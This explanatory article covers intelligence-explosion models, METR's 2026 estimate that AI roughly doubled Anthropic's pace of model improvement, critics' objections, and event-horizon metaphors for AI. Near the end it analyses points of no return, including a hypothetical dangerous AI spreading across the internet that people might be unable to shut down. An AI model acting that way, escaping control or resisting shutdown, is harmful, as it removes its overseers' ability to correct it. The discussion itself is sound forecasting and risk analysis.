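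In the simulations, AI had about a 60% chance of making at least three years of progress, at the recent overall pace, within one year, and about a 20% chance of making at least ten. Making 30 years of progress in one would take a major change in how AI works or far more room for improvement than Davidson and Houlden expect. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the exact numbers. Even so, the model shows that an intelligence explosion could be dramatic and still stop after a limited gain.

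### Computing power and experiments

AI researchers need computers for experiments as well as for thinking. If the number of chips stays fixed, most of the AI researchers in a laboratory with a million of them may be waiting for results. Davidson and Houlden account for this by treating research input as a mixture of thinking and computing power, with equal weight on each in their median case. Doubling thinking alone then counts as only half a doubling of research input, which halves r. Their estimate of 1.2 already includes this reduction.

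The same simple model predicts the jump at full automation. Thirty times as many researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast, do 900 times as much thinking. Because computing power is fixed, the higher speed makes progress only about 5.5 times faster. The extra researchers multiply that by only 2.8, because they also get in each other's way. The two effects together make progress 15 times faster.

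Mixing the two inputs in this way assumes that more thinking can always make up for scarce computing power, though less and less efficiently. If the inputs are instead what economists call complements, each of little use without the other, the number of chips would eventually cap research effort R, and extra thinking would add nothing. With R constant, the growth rate falls in proportion to A^(−β), whatever the value of λ. If β is 0.5, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the last, so the intelligence explosion doesn't last.

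*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether thinking can replace computing power in AI research. The basic model suggested that it can, fairly easily. A second model, which accounted for the growing size of the leading AI systems, suggested that the two are complements, meaning that more of one is of limited use without more of the other. The data cover only four companies, and the answer depends on whether a small experiment can teach researchers what they need to know about a very large system.

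One reply to the objection is that cleverer researchers would waste less computing power, because they could run smaller experiments, choose them better and stop the hopeless ones early. AI researchers consulted for the scenario *AI 2027* expected to make progress only 40% more slowly with a tenth of their computing power. These are guesses about an unfamiliar situation, but they suggest that present laboratories could use their computing power more efficiently.

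Davidson and Houlden add that the most valuable experiments use almost as much computing power as training a leading model. Laboratories have bought far more chips, but leading models have grown too, so the number of these experiments a laboratory can run has not really risen. If software improved quickly anyway, a fixed stock of chips might slow progress less than it seems. But allowing for the size of leading models led Whitfill and Wu to conclude that thinking cannot easily replace computing power.

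Epoch AI is also cautious, because software and hardware have historically improved at similar rates. Better hardware may have let researchers try more complex ideas, in which case software progress would become harder without further hardware gains. But the stock of chips can also grow. If AI attracts investment in chips or helps design them, the combined loop of software and hardware can accelerate even when software alone could not, though each cycle takes longer because it involves factories.

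### The time it takes to go round the loop

Before a new AI can help build its successor, engineers have to design, train, test and deploy it. The growth equation leaves out this delay because it treats improvement as continuous, like interest that compounds at every instant. Ord (2026) added the delay to the model in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* and found that infinite growth becomes much harder to achieve.

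Suppose an AI starts with an ability of 2 and improves at a yearly rate equal to the square of its ability. If improvement is continuous, its ability reaches infinity in six months. If the AI improves once a year instead, each time adding the square of its current ability, its ability goes from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and, after four years, about 3.3 million. This is faster than exponential growth, but it never reaches infinity, because by any given date the AI has improved only a finite number of times, each time by a finite amount.

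Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, calls the time for one pass through the loop the generation time. Infinite growth by a fixed date requires infinitely many generations before that date, so generation times must shrink towards zero quickly enough that their sum is finite. Ability must also rise without limit, but it does not have to rise quickly. If the nth generation takes 1/n of a year, the total time is infinite, so even enormous gains per generation don't produce infinite growth by any fixed date. If it takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, the total time is finite, and a gain of only 1/n per generation is enough.

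In an early model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on, until speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord points out that in reality chipmaking needs more and more labour and money, and that there are limits to how quickly a factory can produce a new kind of chip.

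Generation time is the length of each round, while doubling time also depends on how much each round adds. If every round takes a year but the gains keep getting larger, the doubling time can shrink towards zero while the generation time stays the same. Growth is then faster than exponential but never infinite. The one-month limit in the earlier example was stricter because it applied to doublings, which ruled out ever-larger gains per round.

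Continuous models can also produce growth that is faster than exponential but has no vertical asymptote (a date at which the curve reaches infinity). In Ord's example, the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of A. The number of digits in A then grows exponentially, from 3 to 6 to 12 to 24, but A is finite on every date. This could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number of researchers grew. In the usual equation, where growth depends on a power of A, any growth faster than exponential has an asymptote. With a minimum generation time, Ord considers faster-than-exponential growth without an asymptote to be the default form of explosive growth.

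That minimum depends on what the AI is improving. Ord suggests that designing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines might take decades, finding a better way to train models might take months, and improving the software around an existing model might take only seconds. The quickest loops affect only a small part of the system, so they probably run out of improvements soon unless the slower ones also make progress. *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey from November 2026, adds that checking whether each new system is better takes more and more resources. It also notes that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily shorten the next one.

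Training is the most obvious delay, but AI could also shorten it. If a training run takes four months and software becomes 16 times more efficient, developers could train an equally capable model in about a week, though they could not also use that gain to make the model more capable. Davidson and Houlden tested a version of their model in which developers use some of their gains to train faster, and their broad conclusion did not change. Eth and Davidson considered repeated improvements in training speed, but did not suggest that these could continue for ever.

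Ord thinks an intelligence explosion might go through several phases. While people do the research, AI improves exponentially. As AI takes over the research, the generation time falls towards the limit set by machine speed, and growth is faster than exponential. Once it can fall no further, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, if each generation still multiplies ability by the same factor. Eventually ability approaches a ceiling and progress slows. Ord suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times, because a fall in them could matter as much as a rise in test scores.

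### Harder problems and a slow world

Hanson and the philosopher Max More made less mathematical versions of these objections in replies to Vinge in the late 1990s. Hanson argued that people tend to find the easiest improvements first, so a smarter AI would face harder problems than its predecessor. More argued that even a superintelligence would have to work with slow people, institutions and machinery.

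Hanson's point corresponds to β in the growth equation. Improvements almost certainly get harder, but this prevents an explosion only if the extra difficulty outweighs the extra research ability, that is, if r is below 1. More's point is about the minimum generation time and the supply of computing power. Faster thinking does not make concrete set faster, and a factory may still take years to build. This is a strong reason to doubt that chip production could double in days, but a weaker objection to an explosion in software alone, which could take place in existing data centres.

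### What an infinity in the formula means

Ord doubts that anyone working on these models believes ability will become infinite on some date. The formula must stop being valid by the time it gives an infinite value. Physicists often treat such points in their own models as a sign that something the model left out must take over beforehand. In an intelligence explosion, that could be a minimum generation time, a shortage of chips or training data, or a limit on how good software can be.

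Which limit comes first depends on r and the height of the ceiling. In the example with r at 1.2, doublings do not shrink to a month until software has become about 70 billion times more efficient, after nearly 14 years. Davidson and Houlden's ceiling might stop progress well before that. With r at 2, the one-month limit applies after only a 256-fold gain, long before any ceiling in their range.

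Events near that date can still be knowable even though the formula fails there. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to estimates of world population and found that it became infinite on 13 November 2026. The date has now passed with a little over eight billion people alive. The curve had described much of human history fairly well, but it failed because birth rates fell and population growth has been slowing since the 1960s. Demographers could observe the fall in birth rates and include it in their forecasts.

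A measure of an AI's ability can reach infinity without the AI having unlimited intelligence. Ord's example is the average time an AI works before making a mistake. If the AI becomes perfectly reliable at some kind of task, this time becomes infinite, but its success rate has only reached 100%. The AI might still be unable to do other kinds of task, or might do the same task far more slowly than a better system would.

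It is also hard to tell in advance whether growth is heading for an infinity. If an AI's ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it would be growing faster than exponentially. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, ability would still be finite on every date. Ord argues that without strong assumptions about the equation, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. An r above 1 is some evidence for an explosion, but r might fall as the easy improvements run out.

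In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord thinks AI improving AI would probably not cause an intelligence explosion, though he finds one credible. He does not conclude from his mathematics that progress would be slow enough to manage. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed then stayed constant, people would have to deal with a decade of AI progress every year, even without runaway feedback or infinite progress.

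## How much AI was speeding up AI research in late 2026

Until late 2026, outsiders mostly had to guess how strong the feedback loop was inside an AI laboratory. That November, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its Claude models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the gain. That is a large change, but an intelligence explosion would need the pace to keep rising, and METR's estimate does not show whether it will.

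### What METR measured

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on work at the company from 12 August to 29 October by a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal figures on test scores, training runs, staff numbers and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic could turn down requests, and midway through the assessment Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. It knew them only from Anthropic's records and employees'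 accounts.

The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI designed. It combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

| METR's estimate | Pace relative to March 2024–October 2025 |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
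| AECI, other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgement, using all the evidence | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised METR |

The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it covers doubt about each model's score but not about which models belong in the comparison. The estimate ranges from 1.1, which would leave hardly any acceleration to explain, to 2.9, depending on how the difficulty of test tasks is assumed to be distributed. According to Brinsa, METR said that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR's overall judgement of about two also draws on evidence it could not publish, and not everyone on its team agreed with that judgement.

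METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before October 2025, in which case some of the doubling is only a return to normal.

Unreleased models affected the result. METR dated them from the day most Anthropic employees could use them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that public models alone could suggest one jump, when Anthropic built its Mythos model, and an otherwise unchanged pace. Including the newer internal models makes a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

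Progress had also accelerated earlier. Epoch AI found that the best score on its own index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time that companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. METR's baseline starts a month before that, so the newer doubling is probably in addition to the earlier speedup. The 2024 speedup also shows that a new training method can nearly double the pace of progress without AI taking over the research.

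### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. On the simplest reading, Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, and would have been improving them about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. METR thought that other factors had played a large part in late 2025, but it confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a cause. It had no decisive evidence about AI's role, and Anthropic's employees disagreed about it, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

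One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, but with AI's help they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. AI was mostly helping people do research instead of doing it alone. METR wrote that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers described early signs that it soon might.

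In informal polls on Slack, Anthropic employees said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. This is consistent with an overall doubling, because an experiment that takes an hour to set up instead of a day may still have to wait a week for computers, and it may fail. METR gave the polls little weight because people had answered them with little thought. In May, it had criticised a more formal Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no" (METR 2026).

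A more serious objection to the 80% figure concerns the computing power used for experiments, as distinct from that used to train the final model. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if AI made researchers much more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong reason to give them more computing power to test their ideas. He uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If both inputs grow tenfold, labour accounts for only 55% of the gain, measured in doublings. Any other cause reduces AI's share further, and Tadepalli puts it below 50%.

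If Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made that power more useful, AI was still an indirect cause of the speed-up. But the speed-up would then depend on the supply of chips, which cannot grow as fast as software can. Yearly figures for Anthropic's experimental computing power would help a lot to show how much of the speed-up came from AI labour.

### Evidence that readers cannot check

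Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's assessment. METR wrote that the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures of acceleration, forecasts and details about bottlenecks. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

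The redactions weaken some findings more than others. METR published its estimates from the benchmark index and explained how they could be wrong, so readers can be fairly confident that Anthropic's scores rose faster. The share due to AI is harder to assess, because readers cannot see some of the evidence that METR used to choose between explanations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis, so readers cannot tell how METR weighed, say, a shortage of chips against a shortage of data. Even people who saw everything remained unsure, since METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

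METR's record gives some reason to trust its judgement. In the same May review, it said that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support a conclusion that METR thought was correct. It also disclosed that one member of the 2026 team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that METR's willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

Outside access also revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August, Brinsa recounts, the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. The private version of its report was less definite, because it described a speed-up of more than twofold as plausible. Its central estimate was just under twofold, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator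 implied a speed-up of 1.97 times. According to Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR concluded that the public report had understated the acceleration overall.

### Anthropic's own threshold

A doubling in the pace of AI progress matters to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it has set itself for handling more dangerous models, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the July 2026 version is met if Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities improving twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating the research, and not faster growth in computing power or other inputs. In the prospectus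 for its stock-market listing, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) comes close to that view. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

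Anthropic could still disagree. METR's doubling applies to well-specified tasks that a computer can grade, while the policy refers to overall capabilities. METR also compared the new pace with a 19-month average. If Anthropic progressed faster than that for a time before AI helped much, double the average might be less than double its fastest earlier pace. But the company only has to expect a doubling, and AI only has to be a plausible cause.

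### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra works at METR, but she took no part in the assessment, did not see the unredacted version and was giving her own opinions. She called it the most important news about AI risk in a couple of years, because she thinks a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on the people doing the research.

A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how well the company's methods use that power. Training power had not begun to grow faster, so the whole speed-up had to come from better methods. For the overall pace of progress to double, methods would have to advance three times as fast if they had previously accounted for half of all progress, or two and a half times as fast if they had accounted for two thirds. Cotra puts the figure at about 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share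 of it are uncertain.

Better methods need both research labour and experiments. Cotra gives the two equal weight, as Davidson and Houlden do in their median case, and assumes that AI has boosted only labour. Progress in methods is then proportional to the square root of labour, so making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour.

Cotra then allows for ideas getting harder to find. Hiring and growth in computing power made up for this at the old pace. At the new pace, researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to provide more and more help just to keep progress from slowing down again. She guesses that, after several months of this, AI must now be multiplying labour by about ten, as if researchers lived through ten days for every day that passes outside.

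Ten is close to the 12 in the Slack polls, but this is weak support because METR put little trust in those polls. The calculation also depends on the assumption about experiments. If experimental computing power had stayed on its old trend, labour would have to rise 6.25-fold for better methods to arrive 2.5 times as fast. If computing power had also reached 2.5 times that trend, as Tadepalli's argument makes possible, labour would need to rise only 2.5-fold.

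Cotra's final step assumes that the acceleration compounds, with better models speeding up researchers, who then produce better models even sooner. On that assumption, she writes, the "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year. If the pace instead stayed at twice the old rate, the next year would bring two years of progress. If it doubled every three months, starting from twice the old rate, the year would bring seven and a half years of progress.

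METR's figures cannot yet show whether the present acceleration is compounding or is a single speed-up, because they compare an average pace before October 2025 with an average pace after it. The 2024 acceleration looks more like a single change of pace. Epoch AI tested which curves best predicted data they had not been fitted to. On the three measures that showed an acceleration, two separate straight lines did best, ahead of curves that keep bending upwards. If the present acceleration compounds, Anthropic's index should climb more steeply in late 2027 than in late 2026, even if computing power grows no faster than before. If the index climbs at about the same rate in both periods, AI has given research a single large speed-up.

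Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, similarly took the assessment as strong evidence that AI would soon fully automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an explosion would follow. It convinced him that a modest gain in a model's score can greatly increase the research work the model does. He also thought it refuted the strongest claims that a shortage of computing power makes extra labour nearly useless. But he thought the shortage could still slow progress later, which he had always found more plausible.

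A doubling does not show whether r is above 1, because some of the acceleration may come from AI taking over more of the work each year, which can't continue once there is no more work to take over.

### Why the newest models are harder to measure

On 20 November METR published a wider update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It found that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and a model's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. In METR's original graph, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The November update adds much longer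 tasks and more open-ended ones.

The old set of tasks had been getting too easy for models for some time. In March, Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the set had few very long tasks, and that METR had often guessed how long those would take a person instead of measuring it. Models were also close to solving every task in the set. Once a model passes nearly every test, its score no longer shows how much further it could go. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers more than 14 months of progress, which makes it almost useless for detecting a change of pace over half a year. Models are also approaching the maximum score on many of the benchmarks behind Anthropic's index.

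Longer tasks only partly solve the problem. Timing a person on a task that takes several weeks is expensive, and whether the result is good is often a matter of opinion. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks require judgement that programmers cannot easily check automatically. Reinforcement learning has been so effective in coding and mathematics because results there can be checked automatically. Choosing a research direction is similar to the two tasks that models did badly, and success can take months to confirm. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

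The two sets of results are compatible, because models can help greatly with the parts of research that have clear answers while people still decide what is worth trying. How far the speed-up can go depends on how much of the work needs that judgement and whether models acquire it.

### The case against an explosion

Ramez Naam, a science-fiction writer and futurist who is usually optimistic about technology, argued in September that the loop is much too weak to sustain itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects extremely fast progress compared with nearly any other technology. But he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger, which puts it between 0.1 and 0.2 on a scale where 1 is self-sustaining. If his scale is comparable with r, this is far below the estimates of 0.83 from chess software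 and 1.2 from Davidson and Houlden's model.

Naam argued that real research is harder than benchmarks, that impressive gains in test scores bring sharply diminishing benefits, and that companies have to spend exponentially more to maintain the same rate of progress. Better AI may be necessary just to prevent a slowdown. He also saw no sign of runaway acceleration in the data.

METR's assessment, published six weeks later, is evidence against a steady pace. But a doubling over about a year is not runaway acceleration, and parts of the new evidence fit Naam's case quite well. In Cotra's calculation, AI multiplies labour by ten but only doubles the speed of progress, a sign of sharply diminishing returns. She and Naam agree that AI must help more and more just to maintain a given pace, but they disagree about whether better models will provide that extra help quickly enough. Davidson thinks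 the recent gain in labour was large relative to the gain in test scores, which favours Cotra's position, but he relies on METR's view of how much AI contributed.

Comparing successive models would help test Naam's estimate, provided that computing power and staff keep growing as before. If each new model speeds up overall progress by a larger factor than the last, his estimate is too low. If that factor stays at about two while Anthropic's employees report ever larger gains in their own productivity, he is probably right. Naam says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that the question needs better data.

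In November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, answered other critics in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). The first was a reader who used AI at work every day and saw nothing like the progress Patel described. Patel conceded that AI is worse than people at almost everything, and that well-defined coding is a small part of an industry that makes up 1% of the economy. He thinks AI research is a special case, because researchers can check many of its results and because progress in it makes AI better at other things too. He expects a future model to make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6.

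On this view, the lack of change in ordinary offices is weak evidence against an explosion, because the change would begin inside AI laboratories. The view also implies that narrow progress in AI research would become general. That prediction would fail if AI came to do most AI research and the resulting models still could not do ordinary jobs, such as the video editing that Patel says GPT-6 cannot do for him.

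Another critic, Cindy Wu, argued that improving a score is easy compared with defining it. In her view, most of the work of building general AI is turning a vague goal into a measure that a model cannot cheat, and finding data to train on. Patel answered that good measures already exist. Researchers can test how well a model predicts text it has never seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. Methods also spread beyond their first use. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding.

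Patel cited an experiment he ran with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, comparing training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data had improved models' initial training more than better designs had. Most of the gain from data came from filtering text and generating artificial text, which machine-learning researchers can do without being experts in other fields. An AI that could do their job could therefore, in principle, improve the data as well.

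METR's tests support an important part of Wu's objection. Designing an evaluation means deciding what to measure, and METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. If that changes, her objection will lose much of its force. Otherwise, people will still have to do the work she considers most difficult, even if models keep improving at tasks with clear answers.

### Which kinds of take-off the figures measure

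METR's figures bear most directly on whether take-off is continuous. In October 2026 Anthropic was about 11 months ahead of where its trend up to October 2025 would have put it. That lead built up over a year, so progress sped up without a sudden leap. A forecaster who had expected AI to speed up research might not have been surprised.

The figures are less informative about Bostrom's clock, which starts when a system reaches roughly human level. Arguably it has not started, because AI cannot yet do the most important parts of model training by itself. Outsiders also can't work out the generation time from these figures, but Anthropic could help them estimate it by publishing the dates on which its employees received each new model.

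A hard take-off depends on the gap between one project and all others, and METR studied only one company. Hanson expected leaks to keep rivals close together, but Anthropic redacted details because they might help rivals catch up. Comparing Anthropic's best internal models with those of other companies at regular intervals would show whether secrecy was widening its lead. Launch dates alone would not be enough, because a company may use a model internally for months before releasing it.

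Benchmark scores at one AI company are not evidence about the economic measures that Christiano and Baumann proposed, or about Cotra's measure of progress in physical technology. A take-off that began with software research might not affect any of these measures until much later.

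## What an event horizon is in physics and in talk about AI

Talk of an event horizon for AI conflates three ideas from general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. An event horizon is a boundary that no signal from inside can cross to reach those outside. A singularity is where the theory fails. A Cauchy horizon is a boundary beyond which earlier conditions no longer determine what happens. An idealised rotating black hole has all three in different places, so the theory can still predict what happens to a traveller who has crossed the event horizon, until the traveller reaches the Cauchy horizon.

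### Three boundaries in a black hole

A black hole is a region from which nothing can escape, not even light. The event horizon is its boundary, with nothing solid there. If the Sun collapsed into a black hole, its horizon would be a sphere with a radius of about three kilometres. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), someone falls in while flashing a light at every tick of her watch. People at a safe distance see the flashes arrive further and further apart, and redder each time, until they can no longer detect them. They never see the flash she sends as she crosses the horizon. She notices nothing unusual. She crosses at a definite time by her own watch, and she can still see light from outside.

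She can't locate the horizon with her instruments, because its position depends on which light will eventually escape, however long that takes. *On the proximity of black hole horizons* (Booth and Martin, 2010) describes how the horizon is already growing before more matter falls in, and how the matter's arrival slows that growth. Light just outside the old boundary would have escaped if nothing more had fallen in, but the incoming matter will trap it, so it was behind the horizon all along. *The Many Definitions of a Black Hole* (Curiel, 2019) calls the event horizon "prescient" for this reason.

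Physicists who want something easier to measure than the event horizon often use the apparent horizon, which is roughly a surface where light sent outwards no longer spreads out. A large team of observers could in principle find it at a single moment, and in Booth and Martin's example it grows only when matter falls through it. But under normal assumptions about matter, the apparent horizon never lies outside the event horizon, so a traveller who waited to reach it before turning back would be too late.

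At a singularity, some paths through space and time end. A traveller on such a path would "run out of world", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it. Some physicists accept this as a surprising fact about the universe. Many others take it as a sign that general relativity has reached its limits, as they do when other theories give infinite answers. For example, the theory that treats light as rays predicts infinite brightness where the rays bunch together. Nobody believes this prediction, because light is a wave and the wave theory gives a finite answer.

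A Cauchy horizon is the limit of what physicists can predict from a complete description of the universe at one moment. Beyond it, the same starting conditions allow more than one future. Idealised rotating black holes have a Cauchy horizon deep inside, although small disturbances might destroy it in real ones. By contrast, physicists can calculate what happens to a traveller after she falls through an event horizon, even though they'll never see it. Curiel writes that the fact that nothing inside can communicate with the outside "does not mean it is not part of the world".

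In physics, an event horizon also keeps the singularity inside it from making events outside unpredictable. If a singularity had no horizon, anything might come out of it, and nobody within sight of it could rely on their forecasts. The physicist Roger Penrose conjectured in 1969 that a horizon always hides the singularity in realistic conditions. Researchers have since found counterexamples to several versions of the conjecture. Talk about AI usually leaves out this protective role and treats the horizon as the point where unpredictability begins.

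### How the phrase became attached to Vinge

Vinge's 1983 image of a black hole referred to its centre, the singularity, and not to its event horizon. He was discussing how far ahead a writer could see. In a longer excerpt quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he wrote that an author who sets a story more than a century ahead needs "a nuclear war in between" to hold back progress enough for the world to remain intelligible.

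In 1998, replying to a group of critics, Vinge explained that he had used "singularity" as a metaphor from general relativity, for a point at which "a smooth simple model fails" and people need a more complex account. He did not mean that anything would become infinite, and he thought that suggestion was the word's greatest weakness. He wrote that he had also wanted the word to convey a "wall" or "prediction horizon".

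A model can fail without making prediction impossible. When the ray theory of light fails, physicists switch to the wave theory and keep predicting. If a forecaster's model of technological progress fails, a better model might likewise restore the forecast. A prediction horizon exists only if no better model is available to the forecaster. Vinge's reasons for thinking none would be available concerned the nature of superhuman minds, not the failure of a curve.

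The image then moved from the centre of the black hole to its edge. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil defended the word "singularity" by comparing the future to a black hole's event horizon, which is hard to see beyond. The writer Kevin Kelly objected to the idea in an essay for his online book The Technium and described how the singularity had become "an impenetrable veil hiding our future from us". Kurzweil (2006) replied in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* that the metaphor referred to the event horizon, not to a point of infinity, and that seeing past it was difficult rather than impossible.

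Kurzweil wrote that matter at the event horizon is dense enough to make it difficult to see past, but a horizon does not need dense matter. A ball of water at its ordinary density, with a couple of hundred million times the Sun's mass, would lie inside its own event horizon. Kurzweil also relied on Hawking radiation, a faint glow that black holes should give off and that might carry information about what fell in, but nobody has observed it. His claim about AI doesn't depend on either point, because people can make rough forecasts of the future without receiving light from it.

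In 2007, Yudkowsky sorted the schools and named the one he associated with Vinge "Event Horizon". The name captures Vinge's opaque wall but leaves out the breakdown of the model, which in physics belongs to the singularity. Other writers treated the horizon and the singularity as the same thing. Computerwoche's *QuickStudy*, a short explainer for business readers, described "singularity" as the cosmologists' word for event horizons. An essay from the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, used the horizon to separate groups of people instead of periods of time. It described some people riding new technology "over the event horizon into invisibility" while the rest could no longer follow what they were doing.

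### Which features carry over to AI

| In physics | In talk about AI | Does the comparison hold? |
|---|---|---|
| No signal gets out past the event horizon | Nobody today can receive news from the world after superintelligence | Hardly, since nobody receives news from next week either |
| Nothing that crosses can return | People can no longer undo what has happened | Yes, but the limit is what people can do, not a law of nature |
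| Nothing nearby marks the crossing | People may pass a point of no return without noticing | Partly, since there may be warning signs |
| Someone who crosses can still look around | People alive at the time can study their new world | Yes, if they survive |
| The theory fails at the singularity | A trend or theory of progress stops applying | Yes |
| Earlier conditions don't settle what lies past a Cauchy horizon | Present knowledge can't show what superintelligence will do | Partly, since the future may be settled even if people can't work it out |

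The best-known feature of an event horizon, that no signal gets out, is the least useful for thinking about AI. No signal reaches us from any future date, yet astronomers can predict eclipses centuries ahead by calculating forward from present conditions. That kind of calculation stops working at a Cauchy horizon, so strong unpredictability resembles a Cauchy horizon more than an event horizon. The resemblance is imperfect, because present conditions are consistent with several futures past a Cauchy horizon, and more computing power would not help. A superintelligence's behavior might follow strictly from how people built it, in which case the only obstacle to predicting it is that nobody has enough intelligence or computing power.

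The idea of a point of no return applies better to AI, but in a weaker sense. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter writes that people usually regard the first superintelligent machines as the point of no return, but that a singularity may already be unavoidable. He compares humanity to a spaceship near an event horizon, which could escape in principle but is doomed in practice because its engines are too weak. His reason is that political resistance to technology and market forces is very difficult, as the slow talks on climate change had shown, though not impossible.

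Hutter's ship must still be outside the horizon, because no engine could save it once it had crossed. Its position resembles an older idea of a black hole, which John Michell worked out from Newton's physics in 1784. Light leaving the surface of Michell's object would fall back, but a rocket could escape by firing its engines for long enough. Whether people have passed a point of no return with AI similarly depends on what they can still do about it, such as using government power to control chips, as well as on the AI. Two countries could face the same AI system at the same time, with only one still able to shut it down.

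Whether an AI event was a point of no return can also depend on what happens later, just as the location of an event horizon does. Suppose that a dangerous AI system spreads across the internet in 2030, and that engineers find a reliable way to remove it in 2032. Then 2030 was not the point of no return. If nobody had found the method, it might have been, although the world in 2031 would have looked the same. An observer in 2031 could estimate the chance of finding a remedy but could not tell from the system itself whether one would be found. Measurable thresholds, like the apparent horizon, are easier to check, but they can be crossed after the point of no return has already passed.

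### Horizons that depend on who is looking

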